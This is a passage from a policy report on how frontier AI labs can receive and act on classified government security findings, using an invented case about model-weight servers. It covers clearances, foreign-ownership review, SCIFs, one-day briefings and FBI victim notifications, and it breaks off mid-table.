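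Inside the company, clearances divide a team that used to share everything. Cleared staff must report certain foreign travel and close personal ties to foreign nationals, which at a lab may include friendships with colleagues. Uncleared staff may reasonably suspect that decisions about their servers are being made in meetings they can't attend, for reasons nobody will tell them. They may also worry about promotion if senior security jobs start going to cleared colleagues. Managers can reduce the resentment by saying openly that some colleagues have clearances and what those colleagues may not discuss, and by requiring a clearance for advancement only where the work needs one.

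### SentinelOne and the loss of clearances

People can also lose a clearance for reasons unrelated to them. On 9 April 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum revoking the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run CISA during the 2020 election and had publicly rejected claims that the vote was rigged. Krebs was by then an executive at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. In the same memorandum, Trump also ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of other people at organisations associated with Krebs, naming SentinelOne, until the agencies had reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest.

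The memorandum did not accuse those employees of mishandling anything. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its staff held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned within about a week, saying he wanted to fight the matter himself. The direct damage was small, mostly because little of the company's business depended on clearances.

A lab in the middle of a repair could suffer more. If its two cleared engineers lost access in April, they could not read the agency's follow-up reports or attend the retest, and they would still be forbidden to tell their colleagues what they had learned in March. A lawsuit probably wouldn't help in time. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges have mostly avoided second-guessing decisions to withhold one.

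Frontier labs publicly disagree with the government over regulation, exports and military use, so they are more exposed than most companies to pressure over their staff's clearances. A lab that fears losing its clearances may also keep quiet when it should object, even if no official ever makes a threat. The practical precaution is to give the lab the unclassified version of every finding early, so that the repair can continue if all its cleared staff suddenly lose access.

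### How many people to clear

Agencies and companies often answer complaints about secrecy by proposing more clearances, and there is a good case for this. A cleared person can compare the tearline with the full report, challenge an unnecessary classification and judge whether a threat justifies shutting down servers. Vetting takes most of a year, so the lab has to have staff vetted before anyone knows what the finding will be. LawAI applies the same reasoning to emergencies, recommending a national reserve of AI experts cleared in advance.

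The argument against clearing individual staff is that they may still be unable to use what they read, as Treasury's officials complained. If all seven eligible engineers read the finding, they couldn't pass it on, so the other five would learn nothing. Each additional reader also gives a foreign intelligence service another person to try to recruit.

Each argument is correct for different people. Clearing someone is most useful when that person can act on the secret without explaining it. In the hypothetical case, an engineer with authority over the controllers could read that the old login is broken and install the January version of the software as routine maintenance. A head of security who read the same sentence would have to ask someone else to install the update and explain why it was urgent.

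Well-run companies normally require a second person to review any change an engineer makes to critical servers, so the lab should clear engineers in pairs, one to make a change and one to approve it. It also needs a cleared executive who can take the servers out of service, and a substitute in case somebody leaves or loses access. That makes four people, of whom perhaps two need Top Secret. Clearing more than four or five seems hard to justify unless the lab already does a lot of classified work. Before these people read any findings, the agency should give them a short list of sentences they may say to uncleared colleagues, such as "finish this update before any other maintenance", so that they don't have to decide on the spot what they may disclose.

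### British secondments

Britain also uses cleared staff from industry by bringing them into a government agency. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, started a scheme called Industry 100 in 2017. Companies lend it employees part-time, often for about a day a week, and continue to pay their salaries. The centre arranges the vetting. Secondees work beside government analysts on tasks such as assessing threats and writing guidance, then return to their ordinary jobs.

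Clearing one of the lab's engineers would be useful for a red-team finding because the engineer could help write the tearline. Working alongside the testers, an engineer who knows how the lab's servers fit together could point out that a sentence is too vague to act on, or that a detail the agency wants to remove is already on the manufacturer's website. The classified details would stay in the building, and the engineer would take away only wording that the agency had approved.

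The British rules on foreign staff are looser too. Non-citizens can hold the vetting level usually needed for Secret material, although particular posts may be closed to them. The main requirement is several years' residence in the UK, so some of the lab's five non-citizens might qualify.

Secondment has drawbacks. The secondee still can't share secrets with colleagues, and may see information about rival companies. The centre's scheme also depends on firms lending skilled staff without payment, which a lab racing its competitors may resent. No public evaluation shows how much the secondees have improved their employers' security.

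An American agency would find it hard to copy the scheme exactly. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits, but LawAI notes that it excludes for-profit companies. An agency can instead appoint an engineer as a temporary expert or consultant, but even the quicker hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and an engineer with shares in the lab could face conflict-of-interest rules. If a lab and an agency expect to run tests every year, that delay is tolerable, and one engineer spending a day a week with the testers might help the other eleven more than six more clearances would.

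## Clearing the company and giving it a secure room

Once the government has cleared four or five of the lab's staff, they can read the classified report in a government office but can't bring a copy back to work. A repair may take weeks, and an engineer may need to check the report again to see which versions of the controllers' software it covered. To keep the report in its own building, the lab needs two more approvals, one for the company and one for the place where it will store the report.

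### Getting a facility clearance

A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company, as an organisation, may have access to classified information. A company can't apply for one itself under *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that it needs access for a legitimate government purpose. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) processes most facility clearances.

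A lab with no classified contract may still qualify. Its test agreement with the agency could probably serve as the basis for sponsorship, because a companion regulation, eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)*, includes memoranda of understanding in its definition of "contracts or agreements". But agencies are often unwilling to sponsor companies or don't know how, according to MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), which the research non-profit prepared for the Pentagon.

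Three posts at the company must be held by people with clearances at least as high as the company's: the senior official who runs it, a facility security officer, and an official responsible for spotting insider threats. All must normally be US citizens, and one person can fill more than one post. At a lab, the senior official would usually be the chief executive, who can't delegate accountability for the classified work. Some chief executives would rather not go through a background check, even if they are citizens.

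Directors and large shareholders with power over the company must either get clearances too or be formally excluded. To exclude a director, the board passes a resolution stating that the director will not see classified information and can't adversely affect the company's classified work.

The clearance brings continuing duties. DCSA inspects cleared companies regularly and may arrive unannounced, and federal regulations (eCFR) allow its inspectors to examine all areas under the company's control. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year and report any damaging information about its cleared employees, suspicious approaches to them, and changes in its ownership. A lab that wants to read one report about its servers might reasonably hesitate to take on these duties.

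It is hard to predict how long the process will take. ISI's *A Guide to Facility Security Clearances* gives a range of several months to a year in practice, compared with 45 days in DCSA's handbook, though ISI sells help with clearances and benefits if they look difficult. Paperwork is one cause of delay. DCSA was rejecting 70 per cent of initial clearance packages in March 2023, according to *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*. Jones reports in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that it was still returning 67 per cent of packages as incomplete by December 2025. The figures may cover different mixes of packages, but they show little sign of improvement.

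Of the two lighter arrangements that might suit a lab, a limited clearance is the better one for a single test. It covers one narrowly defined agreement and only the sponsoring agency's information, and it ends when the need for it ends. The agency must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk. The lab must still meet the ordinary requirements, including having cleared managers.

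The other is a Department of Homeland Security programme for companies that own or run critical infrastructure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP*, the department does much of the security officer's work. But the programme excludes any company that needs to store classified information or already has another classified agreement. It could therefore help a lab's staff read a finding at a government site, but not store it at the lab.

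### Foreign investors, founders and directors

Before clearing a company, DCSA reviews it for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, used or not, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The company discloses its foreign shareholders, directors, loans and income on a standard form, and DCSA decides what protection the company needs.

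| Foreign owner's position | Usual measure | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| No right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder and certifies every year that it has no access to classified information |
| A board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared outside director, who must be a US citizen |
| Control of the company | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board, and the company may need a further decision before it can see Top Secret or compartmented information |
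| Control, but the owner gives up its votes | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares, and the company's access has no special limits |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains that an owner keeps legal title to its shares under a proxy agreement but transfers it to trustees under a voting trust.

Several labs have foreign investors that would appear on the form. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore had joined a funding round. OpenAI's investors include SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi. If such an investor has no right to a board seat, a board resolution may be enough. But DCSA also considers whether a foreign government owns part of the company and whether that government has a record of spying on American targets.

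Foreign money has evidently not kept OpenAI out of classified work. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) lists it among the companies with new Pentagon agreements, along with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection. Such an agreement does not show that a company can keep classified documents in its own offices, because its models may run on another organization's classified network. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was for a time among the only language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, and that it got there through a partnership with Palantir, an established defence contractor.

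Google can hold a facility clearance, but Google DeepMind's British company in London cannot, because a company must be organised under US law and located in the United States to get one. If London staff ran the affected servers, the American agency would probably have to share the finding through the British government.

A founder who runs an American lab but is not a US citizen would also be an obstacle. The founder could not normally serve as the senior official, and the board could hardly certify that the person in charge has no power to affect classified work. The lab could set up an American subsidiary headed by a citizen and ask DCSA to exclude the parent company from access. But the regulation allows this only if the subsidiary does all the classified work, and the two companies may share classified information only if both are cleared. So the subsidiary's staff could read about the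 broken login but could not explain it to the parent's engineers, who run the servers.

FOCI review can take longer than the repair. Contractors told MITRE that review and mitigation commonly take 40 weeks or more. If a sponsor started the process on 9 March, the day of the hypothetical test, 40 weeks would end on 14 December, five months after the foreign service's deadline for its planned attack.

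MITRE's evidence deserves some caution. MITRE says its study draws on the experience of 6,734 companies, but its researchers collected data from 105 organisations. They reached the larger number by counting the companies represented by trade councils and security firms in the sample. Contractors also have an interest in lighter rules. Even so, 105 organisations is a respectable sample, and the complaint about delay fits DCSA's figures on returned paperwork.

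### What a SCIF requires

The strictest storage rules apply to compartmented intelligence. Under Intelligence Community Directive 705, issued in 2010, people may store, read or discuss it only in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). In the invented case, the rule covers only the intelligence about the foreign service, which the engineers don't need for the repair. A lab should therefore check whether it needs a SCIF before paying for one.

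A SCIF can be one room in an ordinary office. The largest facilities fit the description in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) of buildings with thick concrete walls, armed guards and computers cut off from outside networks. The technical specifications that accompany the directive cover the following features, among others.

- **Construction.** The walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling, so nobody can climb over them above the ceiling tiles. Metal bars or a similar barrier block any duct larger than 96 square inches.
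- **Sound.** A person outside may faintly hear loud speech but must not be able to understand it. Rooms with loudspeakers or video calls need thicker soundproofing.
- **Entry.** The main door has an approved combination lock for when the room is empty and an access control system for when people are working inside. An alarm covers the room whenever it is unoccupied.
- **Phones.** Personal phones and smartwatches normally stay outside. Desk phones must be unable to pick up conversation when nobody is using them.
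- **Networks.** Classified computers need separate authorisation and can't connect to the company's ordinary network. Officials also assess whether signals leaking from the equipment could reveal what is on it.

An intelligence agency accredits the room. The Defense Intelligence Agency does this for most defence contractors, and the NSA does it for rooms used for its own work. The company needs a sponsor. Before building starts, the accrediting official must also approve a plan for keeping the construction secure, because a builder could hide a microphone in a wall. An inspection follows when the room is finished.

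Companies can't rely on an approval date. MITRE's respondents described SCIF accreditation times as uneven and unpredictable, and only 43 per cent said the Defense Intelligence Agency had applied its requirements similarly across their last few accreditations. A company may therefore have to alter a room design that was approved at another site.

In September 2026 ClearanceJobs repeated an older estimate that basic security adds at least $50 per square foot to construction costs, and that the most secure facilities can add $1,000 or more per square foot. For a 300-square-foot reading room, that is an extra $15,000 to $300,000 or more. The range is too wide for a budget, and it leaves out alarm monitoring, classified computers and staff. ClearanceJobs puts the cost of a whole SCIF in the millions, presumably for one larger than a reading room.

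Whether the room is worth building depends largely on how often the lab expects to use it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* recommends that the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using flaws nobody else knows about. At that rate, a $300,000 room would cost $15,000 per test over five years. With one test a year, it would cost $60,000 per test, and flying a few people to a secure room elsewhere would be much cheaper.

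### Cheaper places to keep or read a finding

A company with a facility clearance can keep Secret documents in a government-approved safe, without an alarm or a special room. Such a safe costs a few thousand dollars. The lab could store the details of the controllers' login flaw this way, since they are only Secret. DCSA must still approve the arrangement.

Top Secret documents that aren't compartmented can also go in a safe, but the safe needs added protection, such as an alarm or a check by a cleared employee every two hours. The company must number each copy, take an inventory every year and have two people destroy a document together. Asking the agency to put the Secret facts in a separate document would avoid most of this work.

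| Place | What staff can read there | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A government office | Anything the room is accredited for | Staff must travel and can't keep a copy |
| Another company's SCIF | Compartmented material, with approval | The host may be a competitor, and both companies' agencies must agree |
| A commercial shared facility | Whatever its accreditation and the tenant's sponsor allow | The lab still needs a facility clearance |
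| The lab's own safe | Secret documents, or Top Secret with added protection | No compartmented intelligence |
| The lab's own SCIF | All parts of the finding | Cost, and an uncertain wait |

A lab that expects one finding a year is probably best served by a safe for the Secret document and occasional trips to a government office for the rest. MITRE recommends that the Pentagon provide more shared reading and writing rooms for companies on government sites. It also wants a central register of accredited space, to help companies find rooms near their offices, and firmer rules requiring agencies to accept one another's accreditations.

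Shared commercial SCIFs have had supporters for some time. Moshe Schwartz of the National Defense Industrial Association told a House subcommittee that companies could share underused SCIFs the way start-ups share offices, according to Federal News Network's *WeWork model for SCIFs could increase small business participation*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* included a draft law for a pilot programme open to small businesses, universities and "nontraditional defense contractors".

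Congress enacted a similar pilot in December 2024, as section 874 of that year's defence authorisation act. The act gave the Pentagon 180 days, until June 2025, to set it up (CustomsMobile, a site that reprints federal law, has the text). But the pilot covers only small businesses and universities working under existing classified contracts. Congress left out nontraditional contractors, a category that might have included some frontier labs. Those labs are too big to count as small businesses. Another bill, H.R. 6326, would make shared commercial facilities valid workplaces for all types of classified work that the Pentagon authorises (Congress Docket has a summary).

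In September 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced a larger effort, the Secure Space Network, which is to place about 50 mobile SCIFs at military bases, business-support centres and other sites around the country. A mobile SCIF that stayed near a lab for the few weeks of a repair would be nearly ideal. However, the programme is for defence suppliers, and *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy et al., 2026) presents it mainly as an opportunity for companies that already hold clearances. A lab would need its sponsor to argue that securing model weights is defence work.

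Little is public about secure rooms at the AI companies themselves. The large cloud companies advertise classified data centres that they run for the government, so they must have accredited space. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes its deal to provide AI for classified environments, but such a deal need not involve a SCIF at the company's offices. The rules forbid companies to use a facility clearance in advertising, so a lab's silence doesn't show whether it has one. The rules do let them mention clearances in job advertisements, which are probably the best public clue.

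### Knake's classified network

A company with an approved room could receive findings electronically, without sending anyone to collect them. Robert Knake, a former cybersecurity official in President Obama's White House, proposed a network for this in a Council on Foreign Relations brief, *Sharing Classified Cyber Threat Information With the Private Sector* (covered in Inside Cybersecurity, *Knake, former NSC cyber director, calls for revamp of info-sharing process*, May 2018). The Pentagon already ran one, called DIBNET-S, for cleared defence contractors. Knake wanted the Department of Homeland Security to build another for banks, power companies and other firms critical to the economy.

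Knake recognised the existing clearance rules would keep many of these firms out. He proposed letting the department decide which companies and staff to clear, without requiring chief executives or directors to hold clearances or be US citizens. The department would start with the cyber intelligence teams at companies where an attack could be catastrophic, and could charge fees to cover the cost. Intelligence agencies would also collect more information about threats to these companies, partly in response to the companies' requests.

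Knake also set out the main objections. About five million Americans already held clearances, and adding more would increase the risk of a leak like Edward Snowden's and lengthen the queue for background checks. The United States had long argued that governments should not spy to help their own companies commercially, and intelligence officers might say that protecting private firms was not their job. Knake answered that the network would carry only defensive information, to people who needed it, and that a presidential order already directed agencies to consider private companies' needs.

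His answer on leaks is only partly convincing. Restricting the network to defensive information would limit what one disloyal user could take, but an entry on the broken login would still be extremely useful to an attacker. A network for red-team findings would need to show each finding only to the company it concerns, which would remove much of the network's advantage.

There is no public sign that the department ever built the network. Knake (2019) argued for the idea again in testimony to Congress that October. That December, a presidential advisory council recommended a command centre where government analysts and company staff would sit together and share classified information as it arrived. The council developed that idea further in its report, NIAC (2023).

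The department's programme for critical infrastructure adopted one feature that Knake wanted. The executive who signs the agreement with the department must hold a clearance, but need not be the chief executive. But the programme excludes companies that need to store classified information, so it could not easily support a network that delivers classified documents to companies' offices.

A lab might not have been eligible for Knake's network either. The list of companies he wanted to start with comes from President Obama's 2013 cybersecurity order, which bars the department from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. Approval to join a classified network can also be slow, even for defence contractors. MITRE describes companies waiting more than a year for access to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's main network for Secret information.

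### The engineers' tools stay outside

Even if the lab gets everything it asked for, a cleared engineer reading the full report in the lab's secure room (SCIF) can't reach its ordinary network, which holds the network diagrams, code, server logs and the system for assigning repairs. The engineer's laptop has to stay in a locker outside, and the room's computers can't connect to that network. To check whether a sentence in the report applies to a particular server, the engineer has to memorise the sentence, leave the room, log in to check, and come back.

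The lab can easily bring printed network diagrams into the room. It could also load a copy of the controllers' software onto an authorised classified computer, where the cleared engineers could study the flaw and test a repair. This would work quite well in the invented case because the software is small and the manufacturer already has a fix. It would work badly for a flaw spread through the lab's own code. Nevo notes that leading labs' codebases can run to billions of lines, and a copy in the room would be out of date within hours. Somebody would also have to check the engineers' repair for classified information before it was copied back to the ordinary network, since the new code might reveal the flaw.

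Moving the engineers and their servers inside the secure area would avoid these transfers. Nevo proposes highly secure data centres that the government would own and run with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He told AI Frontiers that his highest level of security would not put a whole lab in a SCIF, because most of the lab's work doesn't require direct access to the weights. Only small groups working directly on the most advanced models would face the strictest rules. Until these data centres exist, cleared engineers will have to leave the room to carry out the repair.

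## Classified briefings and one-day access

An agency that can't wait for clearances or a secure room can invite one or two people from the lab to a government building and brief them on the classified findings there. A read-in, the formal admission of a person to particular classified information, can last for a single meeting.

### The legal basis and the checks

*Executive Order 12968* (1995), President Clinton's order on clearances, lets agencies grant access for a temporary need, "such as one-time participation in a classified project". The agency must name a date or event on which the access ends and limit it to information about that project. The person must still meet the order's investigative standards. ODNI's directive on interim access, *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), lists one-time access as a separate form.

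The checks are more extensive for compartmented intelligence. ODNI's *Personnel Security Investigative Standards for Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2018) requires an agency to review the person's full questionnaire, interview them, check government records and open an expedited investigation before it grants even temporary access. A lab should therefore give the agency its attendees' names before the test begins. Temporary access lasts a year at most and is valid only with the agency that granted it.

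The two engineers who already hold Secret clearances have an easier route. The 1995 order lets an agency give a cleared person temporary access to a higher level for up to 180 days, if the need is unlikely to recur and a written record lists the specific information. Access granted on 9 March, the day of the hypothetical test, could last until 5 September. The Defense Department's one-time access is narrower. According to a USALearning training page, it is open only to government personnel, excludes compartmented intelligence, and can't be granted to the same person again for 365 days. Since the NSA is part of that department, a lab should find out early which rules its testers will apply.

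Everyone who attends signs a nondisclosure agreement, which still binds them after the access ends. Attendees may act on what they heard if their actions don't disclose it, but they may not brief their colleagues or write it down at home.

Attendees may have to withhold classified information even from their own boss. The Department of Homeland Security's *Classified National Security Information Program for State, Local, Tribal and Private Sector* (2012) requires company staff cleared under its programme to sign a statement that protecting classified information comes before corporate loyalty. They must resist and report pressure from uncleared colleagues of any rank.

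### Emergency disclosure to people without clearances

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 13526 separately lets agency heads, and officials they designate, share classified information with people who are not normally eligible to receive it. They may do so only in response to an imminent threat to life or "in defense of the homeland". The implementing rule, reprinted in FindLaw's *Emergency authority*, doesn't require a background investigation or mention citizenship, so it could cover the five engineers who can't get an ordinary clearance.

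The official must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, tell them exactly what is classified, and obtain signed nondisclosure agreements. The government keeps custody of any documents in all but the most extraordinary cases. The official must report the disclosure to the originating agency within 72 hours if possible, and within 30 days at the latest. The information stays classified, so the recipients can't pass it on.

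The Department of Homeland Security's version, in FindLaw's *Emergency release of classified information*, shortens the maximum time for reporting to seven days and lets an official who must speak immediately collect the signature afterwards.

The rules do not define "defense of the homeland", which leaves room for argument. If an agency saw a foreign service copying a lab's model weights, it could reasonably call that an emergency. A successful friendly test would be much harder to describe that way. In the invented case, the agency has moderate confidence that there is a plan to break in before July, but on 9 March that is nearly four months away. If the controllers were still vulnerable in late June, the argument for an emergency would be far stronger, but the lab would have lost the time it needed to repair them.

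The 2012 Homeland Security directive cites the power to grant one-day access as a reason not to clear people just in case of an emergency. That reasoning is sensible for a hurricane or a bomb threat, but it suits red-team findings poorly because a weakness is best fixed before anyone is about to exploit it.

### The firmware briefings of 2010

The best-documented briefings took place under the Enduring Security Framework, a partnership between the government and large technology and defence companies that began in 2008 and 2009. The partnership has three tiers, according to its own history (Enduring Security Framework, 2024). Chief executives and senior officials set its direction, technology chiefs and the heads of the NSA and CISA oversee projects, and panels of specialists do the technical work.

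KUNC's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (2012), a story by NPR's Tom Gjelten, reports that a group of chief executives, from companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard, came to Washington two or three times a year and received one-day Top Secret clearances for briefings. In spring 2010 officials told them, "We can turn your computer into a brick," meaning that an attacker could permanently disable a computer by rewriting its firmware, the low-level software that starts it and controls its hardware. Officials also described some of the cyberweapons that the United States had built for use against its adversaries. How the government vetted the executives is not public.

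The manufacturers already knew about the flaw in the firmware's design but had not realised that an attacker could use it to destroy a machine. After the briefing they ordered changes that fixed it, and no damage occurred. The Enduring Security Framework dates its firmware project from September 2010 to June 2011, so most of a year of engineering followed the executives' alarm. Anne Neuberger, the partnership's first chief, credits the early work with protecting millions of machines from "an imminent threat".

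Nobody outside the partnership has published a check of that figure, but the sequence of events makes it plausible that the briefing helped. In an email to Google's Eric Schmidt, which the NSA later released, General Keith Alexander, then the agency's director, named Intel, AMD, HP, Dell and Microsoft as the companies that did most of the industry's work. The exchange between Schmidt and Alexander (2012) also shows that the partnership had by then settled on a different order, in which specialists from Google, Apple and Microsoft first agreed on security principles for mobile phones. Alexander then invited chief executives to a classified briefing to show them the threats and "seek their commitment" to the work.

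It is better for a lab to have a plan ready before its executives hear the secret, so that they have something to approve. Alexander planned a four-hour session in a secure facility near San Jose airport, but Schmidt replied that he couldn't come because he would be on the east coast that week. Any method that requires chief executives to attend is prone to such scheduling conflicts.

The firmware story also shows how little listeners can check. In 2013 the NSA told the television programme *60 Minutes* that it had discovered a foreign state's plan to destroy computers in this way. NPR's sources had traced the 2010 warning to research into a design flaw, and described what an adversary could conceivably do. emptywheel's *Did NSA Just Reveal Its China BIOS Story Was Made Up?* (2017) points out that the plot does not appear in the readable parts of the NSA's notice to Congress about its disclosures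 to the programme. This is weak evidence that the NSA invented the plot, because the plot could be in the parts the NSA blacked out, and the warning could have come from both research and intelligence.

It hardly mattered for the repair who was right, because the manufacturers' engineers could confirm the flaw by testing the firmware on their own machines. But a chief executive deciding how much to spend, and how fast, had to take the officials' word about the threat.

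### Briefings on China from 2018

In autumn 2018, Senator Mark Warner, a former venture capitalist and the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, began taking intelligence officials to meet technology companies, investors and universities. Euronews (2019), carrying an NBC News story, reports that he wanted to tell these groups about the tactics China was using against American competitiveness and security. Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, and Bill Evanina, the head of counterintelligence, took part, as did several Republican senators.

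About a dozen venture capitalists attended one session in the Senate's SCIF, leaving their phones and watches at the door, according to Magzter. By June 2019, Warner had held 11 of these one-day meetings and thought more was needed, according to C4ISRNET's *Should the US declassify intel to counter growing Chinese threats* (2019).

There is no public measure of what the listeners did afterwards. Warner said his views on trade with China had changed over a few years and "many, many classified briefings", which suggests a single afternoon may not change many minds. Senator Marco Rubio, who also took part, told The Record that one meeting with the telecommunications industry doesn't reach everyone in it.

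Warner later tried to give the same message in public at a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2021), where he said he had long wanted to open up the briefings so that companies, universities and the public could understand the threats. If much of the material could be presented in an open hearing, secrecy was probably not essential to the argument, though it may have helped persuade busy investors to attend.

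### The Salt Typhoon meetings

In 2024, investigators found that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several large American telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. On 22 November, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Neuberger, by then his deputy, met telecommunications executives at the White House to share intelligence on the intrusions. The White House announced the meeting but did not disclose what the executives heard.

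In early December, the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from three allied countries published unclassified advice for network engineers. The advice included moving the connections administrators use onto a separate network, similar to the repair in the invented case. Neuberger said that week that at least eight American companies had been affected and that she did not believe any had fully removed the intruders. At the end of the month, AT&T and Verizon announced that their networks were secure.

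It is impossible to tell how much the White House meeting contributed, because the companies had been investigating for weeks and their engineers received written advice within two weeks. For a lab, the fast written advice is the part worth copying, since the people doing the repair could read it, keep it and argue about it.

### When a briefing changes nothing

In February 2018, intelligence agencies briefed election officials from all 50 states on foreign threats to elections. Most of the officials had no clearance, so the agencies gave them a "one-time limited read-in", according to a spokesperson quoted in CyberScoop's *ODNI holds classified briefings on election security for all 50 states*. A month later, only about 20 of 150 state and local officials had clearances, according to Axios' *Nielsen* (2018).

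Kim Wyman, Washington's secretary of state, said afterwards that the briefing had confirmed what she knew but added little. The day after the briefing, New Hampshire's Bill Gardner still had to ask how sure officials were that Russia was behind a breach of Illinois's voter registration system. Mac Warner of West Virginia complained in Route Fifty's *State Officials Want More Election Security Intel From Feds* (2018) that signing an agreement and then being unable to talk had "made it worse than what we had before".

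These officials heard mainly about an adversary's intentions, which they could neither check nor discuss, whereas the computer makers had heard about a specific flaw in their own products and could order their staff to fix it. The Department of Homeland Security (2018) briefed suppliers of election equipment that October, who could at least change their products.

A briefing can persuade an executive to spend money or prioritize a repair. It rarely prepares anyone to make the repair, because the listeners leave without notes and are often senior staff who have not done hands-on technical work in years.

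### Preparing for a useful session

The lab should send two of the people it would choose for full clearances: an engineer with authority over the affected systems and the executive who can take those systems out of service. The two engineers with Secret clearances are the obvious candidates for the engineer's place. If the agency will admit only the chief executive, the lab should ask for a working-level session first, an order the Enduring Security Framework came to adopt.

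Before the meeting, uncleared engineers can write a numbered list of perhaps twenty repairs they could make to the weight servers, with the time and cost of each. They don't need to know the finding to do this. The attendees can then ask the briefers which repairs to make first and leave with only the approved item numbers, so they don't have to remember technical details. The agency may want to include a few unnecessary repairs to hide the red team's route.

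The lab should settle four other matters in advance:

- **The agreement.** The lab's lawyers should read it before the day, and find out whether attendees will have to submit later writing for review.
- **The end of access.** Because the 1995 order allows access to end with an event, the lab can ask for it to last until a successful retest. The engineer could then come back with questions.
- **Follow-up calls.** The 2012 Homeland Security directive allows an encrypted phone at a company without a facility clearance, for conversations up to Secret. The user needs a final Secret clearance and a suitable private office, officials must check for foreign ownership, and the user may not take notes.
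- **Approval.** Someone with authority to release unclassified wording should be in the room or on call.

During the briefing, attendees should ask for the information a good tearline would have included, and ask what would make the agency withdraw its warning.

Like other cleared staff, they need approved sentences they can repeat to colleagues, and they should get these in writing before they leave. In the invented case, the sentences might be:

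| What the attendees heard | What they may tell colleagues | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller software lets attackers past the login | "Bring all software on the weight servers up to date within seven days." | Closes the flaw without naming it |
| The testing network can reach the controllers | "Allow connections to the controllers only from the two administration machines." | Removes the lab's own mistake |
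| A foreign service plans to break in before July | "The government has given us good reason to do this first." | Lets managers approve the cost |
| The testers will attack again | "Government testers will check the work when it is finished." | Discourages quiet exceptions |

Colleagues will ask why the servers must be closed, so the attendees also need to know whether they may confirm that a briefing took place. If nobody at the agency will be available that day to approve the wording they can use with colleagues, the lab should ask to postpone the briefing by a day or two. Otherwise the attendees may learn that the servers are open but be unable to tell anyone to close them.

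## Acting on a government warning that gives little detail

When the government tells a company that an intruder is in its network, it is more likely to do so by phone than in a classified briefing. The caller is usually an FBI agent, who often knows more than they are allowed to say. The FBI calls these warnings victim notifications. They concern real break-ins rather than red-team tests, but they provide the best-documented examples of how companies respond to a warning that omits most details.

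The number of such notices frontier labs have received isn't public. The NSA's December 2026 statement about foreign services targeting the labs was a warning of this kind. The passages reporters quoted contained no date, no route and nothing an engineer could search for.

### How the FBI produces a notice

The fullest account of how the FBI notifies victims of cyber intrusions is the Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process*, released in redacted form in April 2019. The FBI may learn of a break-in from the victim, its own investigations or another agency's intelligence. Staff at CyWatch, the FBI's cyber watch centre, rate its severity and send the information to a "threat manager", a headquarters supervisor who coordinates work on a particular threat and decides whether to notify the victim. If so, CyWatch asks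 the victim's local field office to make contact in person, by phone or by email.

The FBI agent who calls a victim may know little about the case. Agents work from a written request called a lead, and they told the auditors that the level of detail depended on who wrote it. The FBI's policy guide explained when to notify a victim but not what to tell them. If the information came from another agency's classified report, the FBI also had to get it downgraded before the agent could pass it on.

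Agents said a useful notice contains the affected internet addresses, the date or range of dates, something the victim can look for in its logs and, in national security cases, an unclassified tearline. The victims told the auditors they wanted nearly the same information: the date and time, an infected address and the observed activity.

### Why the notice is thin

Secrecy is the most common reason a government warning gives little detail. The intelligence that other agencies send the FBI is almost always classified Secret or above, and agents try to get as much of it downgraded as they can.

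An open investigation is another possible reason for the lack of detail. The Attorney General's guidelines require investigators to notify crime victims unless this would interfere with the investigation. The FBI's cyber policy goes further. EPIC's *FBI Victim Notification Procedures ‘Unreliable’ and ‘Incomplete’* (2019) describes the procedures as calling for notice even when it may interfere. EPIC, a privacy group, had obtained an earlier version of them through a lawsuit. The version the auditors read required agents only to "consider" giving notice in such cases, which leaves the decision with the FBI.

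Investigators can have good reasons to withhold information, but the delay harms victims. In July 2021, the criminal group REvil used software made by the company Kaseya to lock the computers of up to 1,500 businesses. The Washington Post later reported that the FBI had secretly obtained the key to unlock them but withheld it for almost three weeks while planning an operation against the group. REvil went offline before the operation began.

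The auditors also found that the need to protect identities had delayed some notices. Intelligence agencies hide the names of American people and organisations in their reports, along with American internet addresses. This protects the victim, but an FBI agent can't phone a company whose name is hidden. An agent also can't freely tell one victim what happened to another, even if the comparison would explain a lot.

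### The 2019 audit

The auditors interviewed 51 FBI officials, visited six field offices and examined about 20,000 database entries from November 2014 to December 2017. They also heard from 14 organisations that had received notices, including companies, universities, utilities and government bodies.

| Question put to the 14 organisations | Number |
|---|---|
| Had at least one notice that came too late or with too little detail to act on | 7 |
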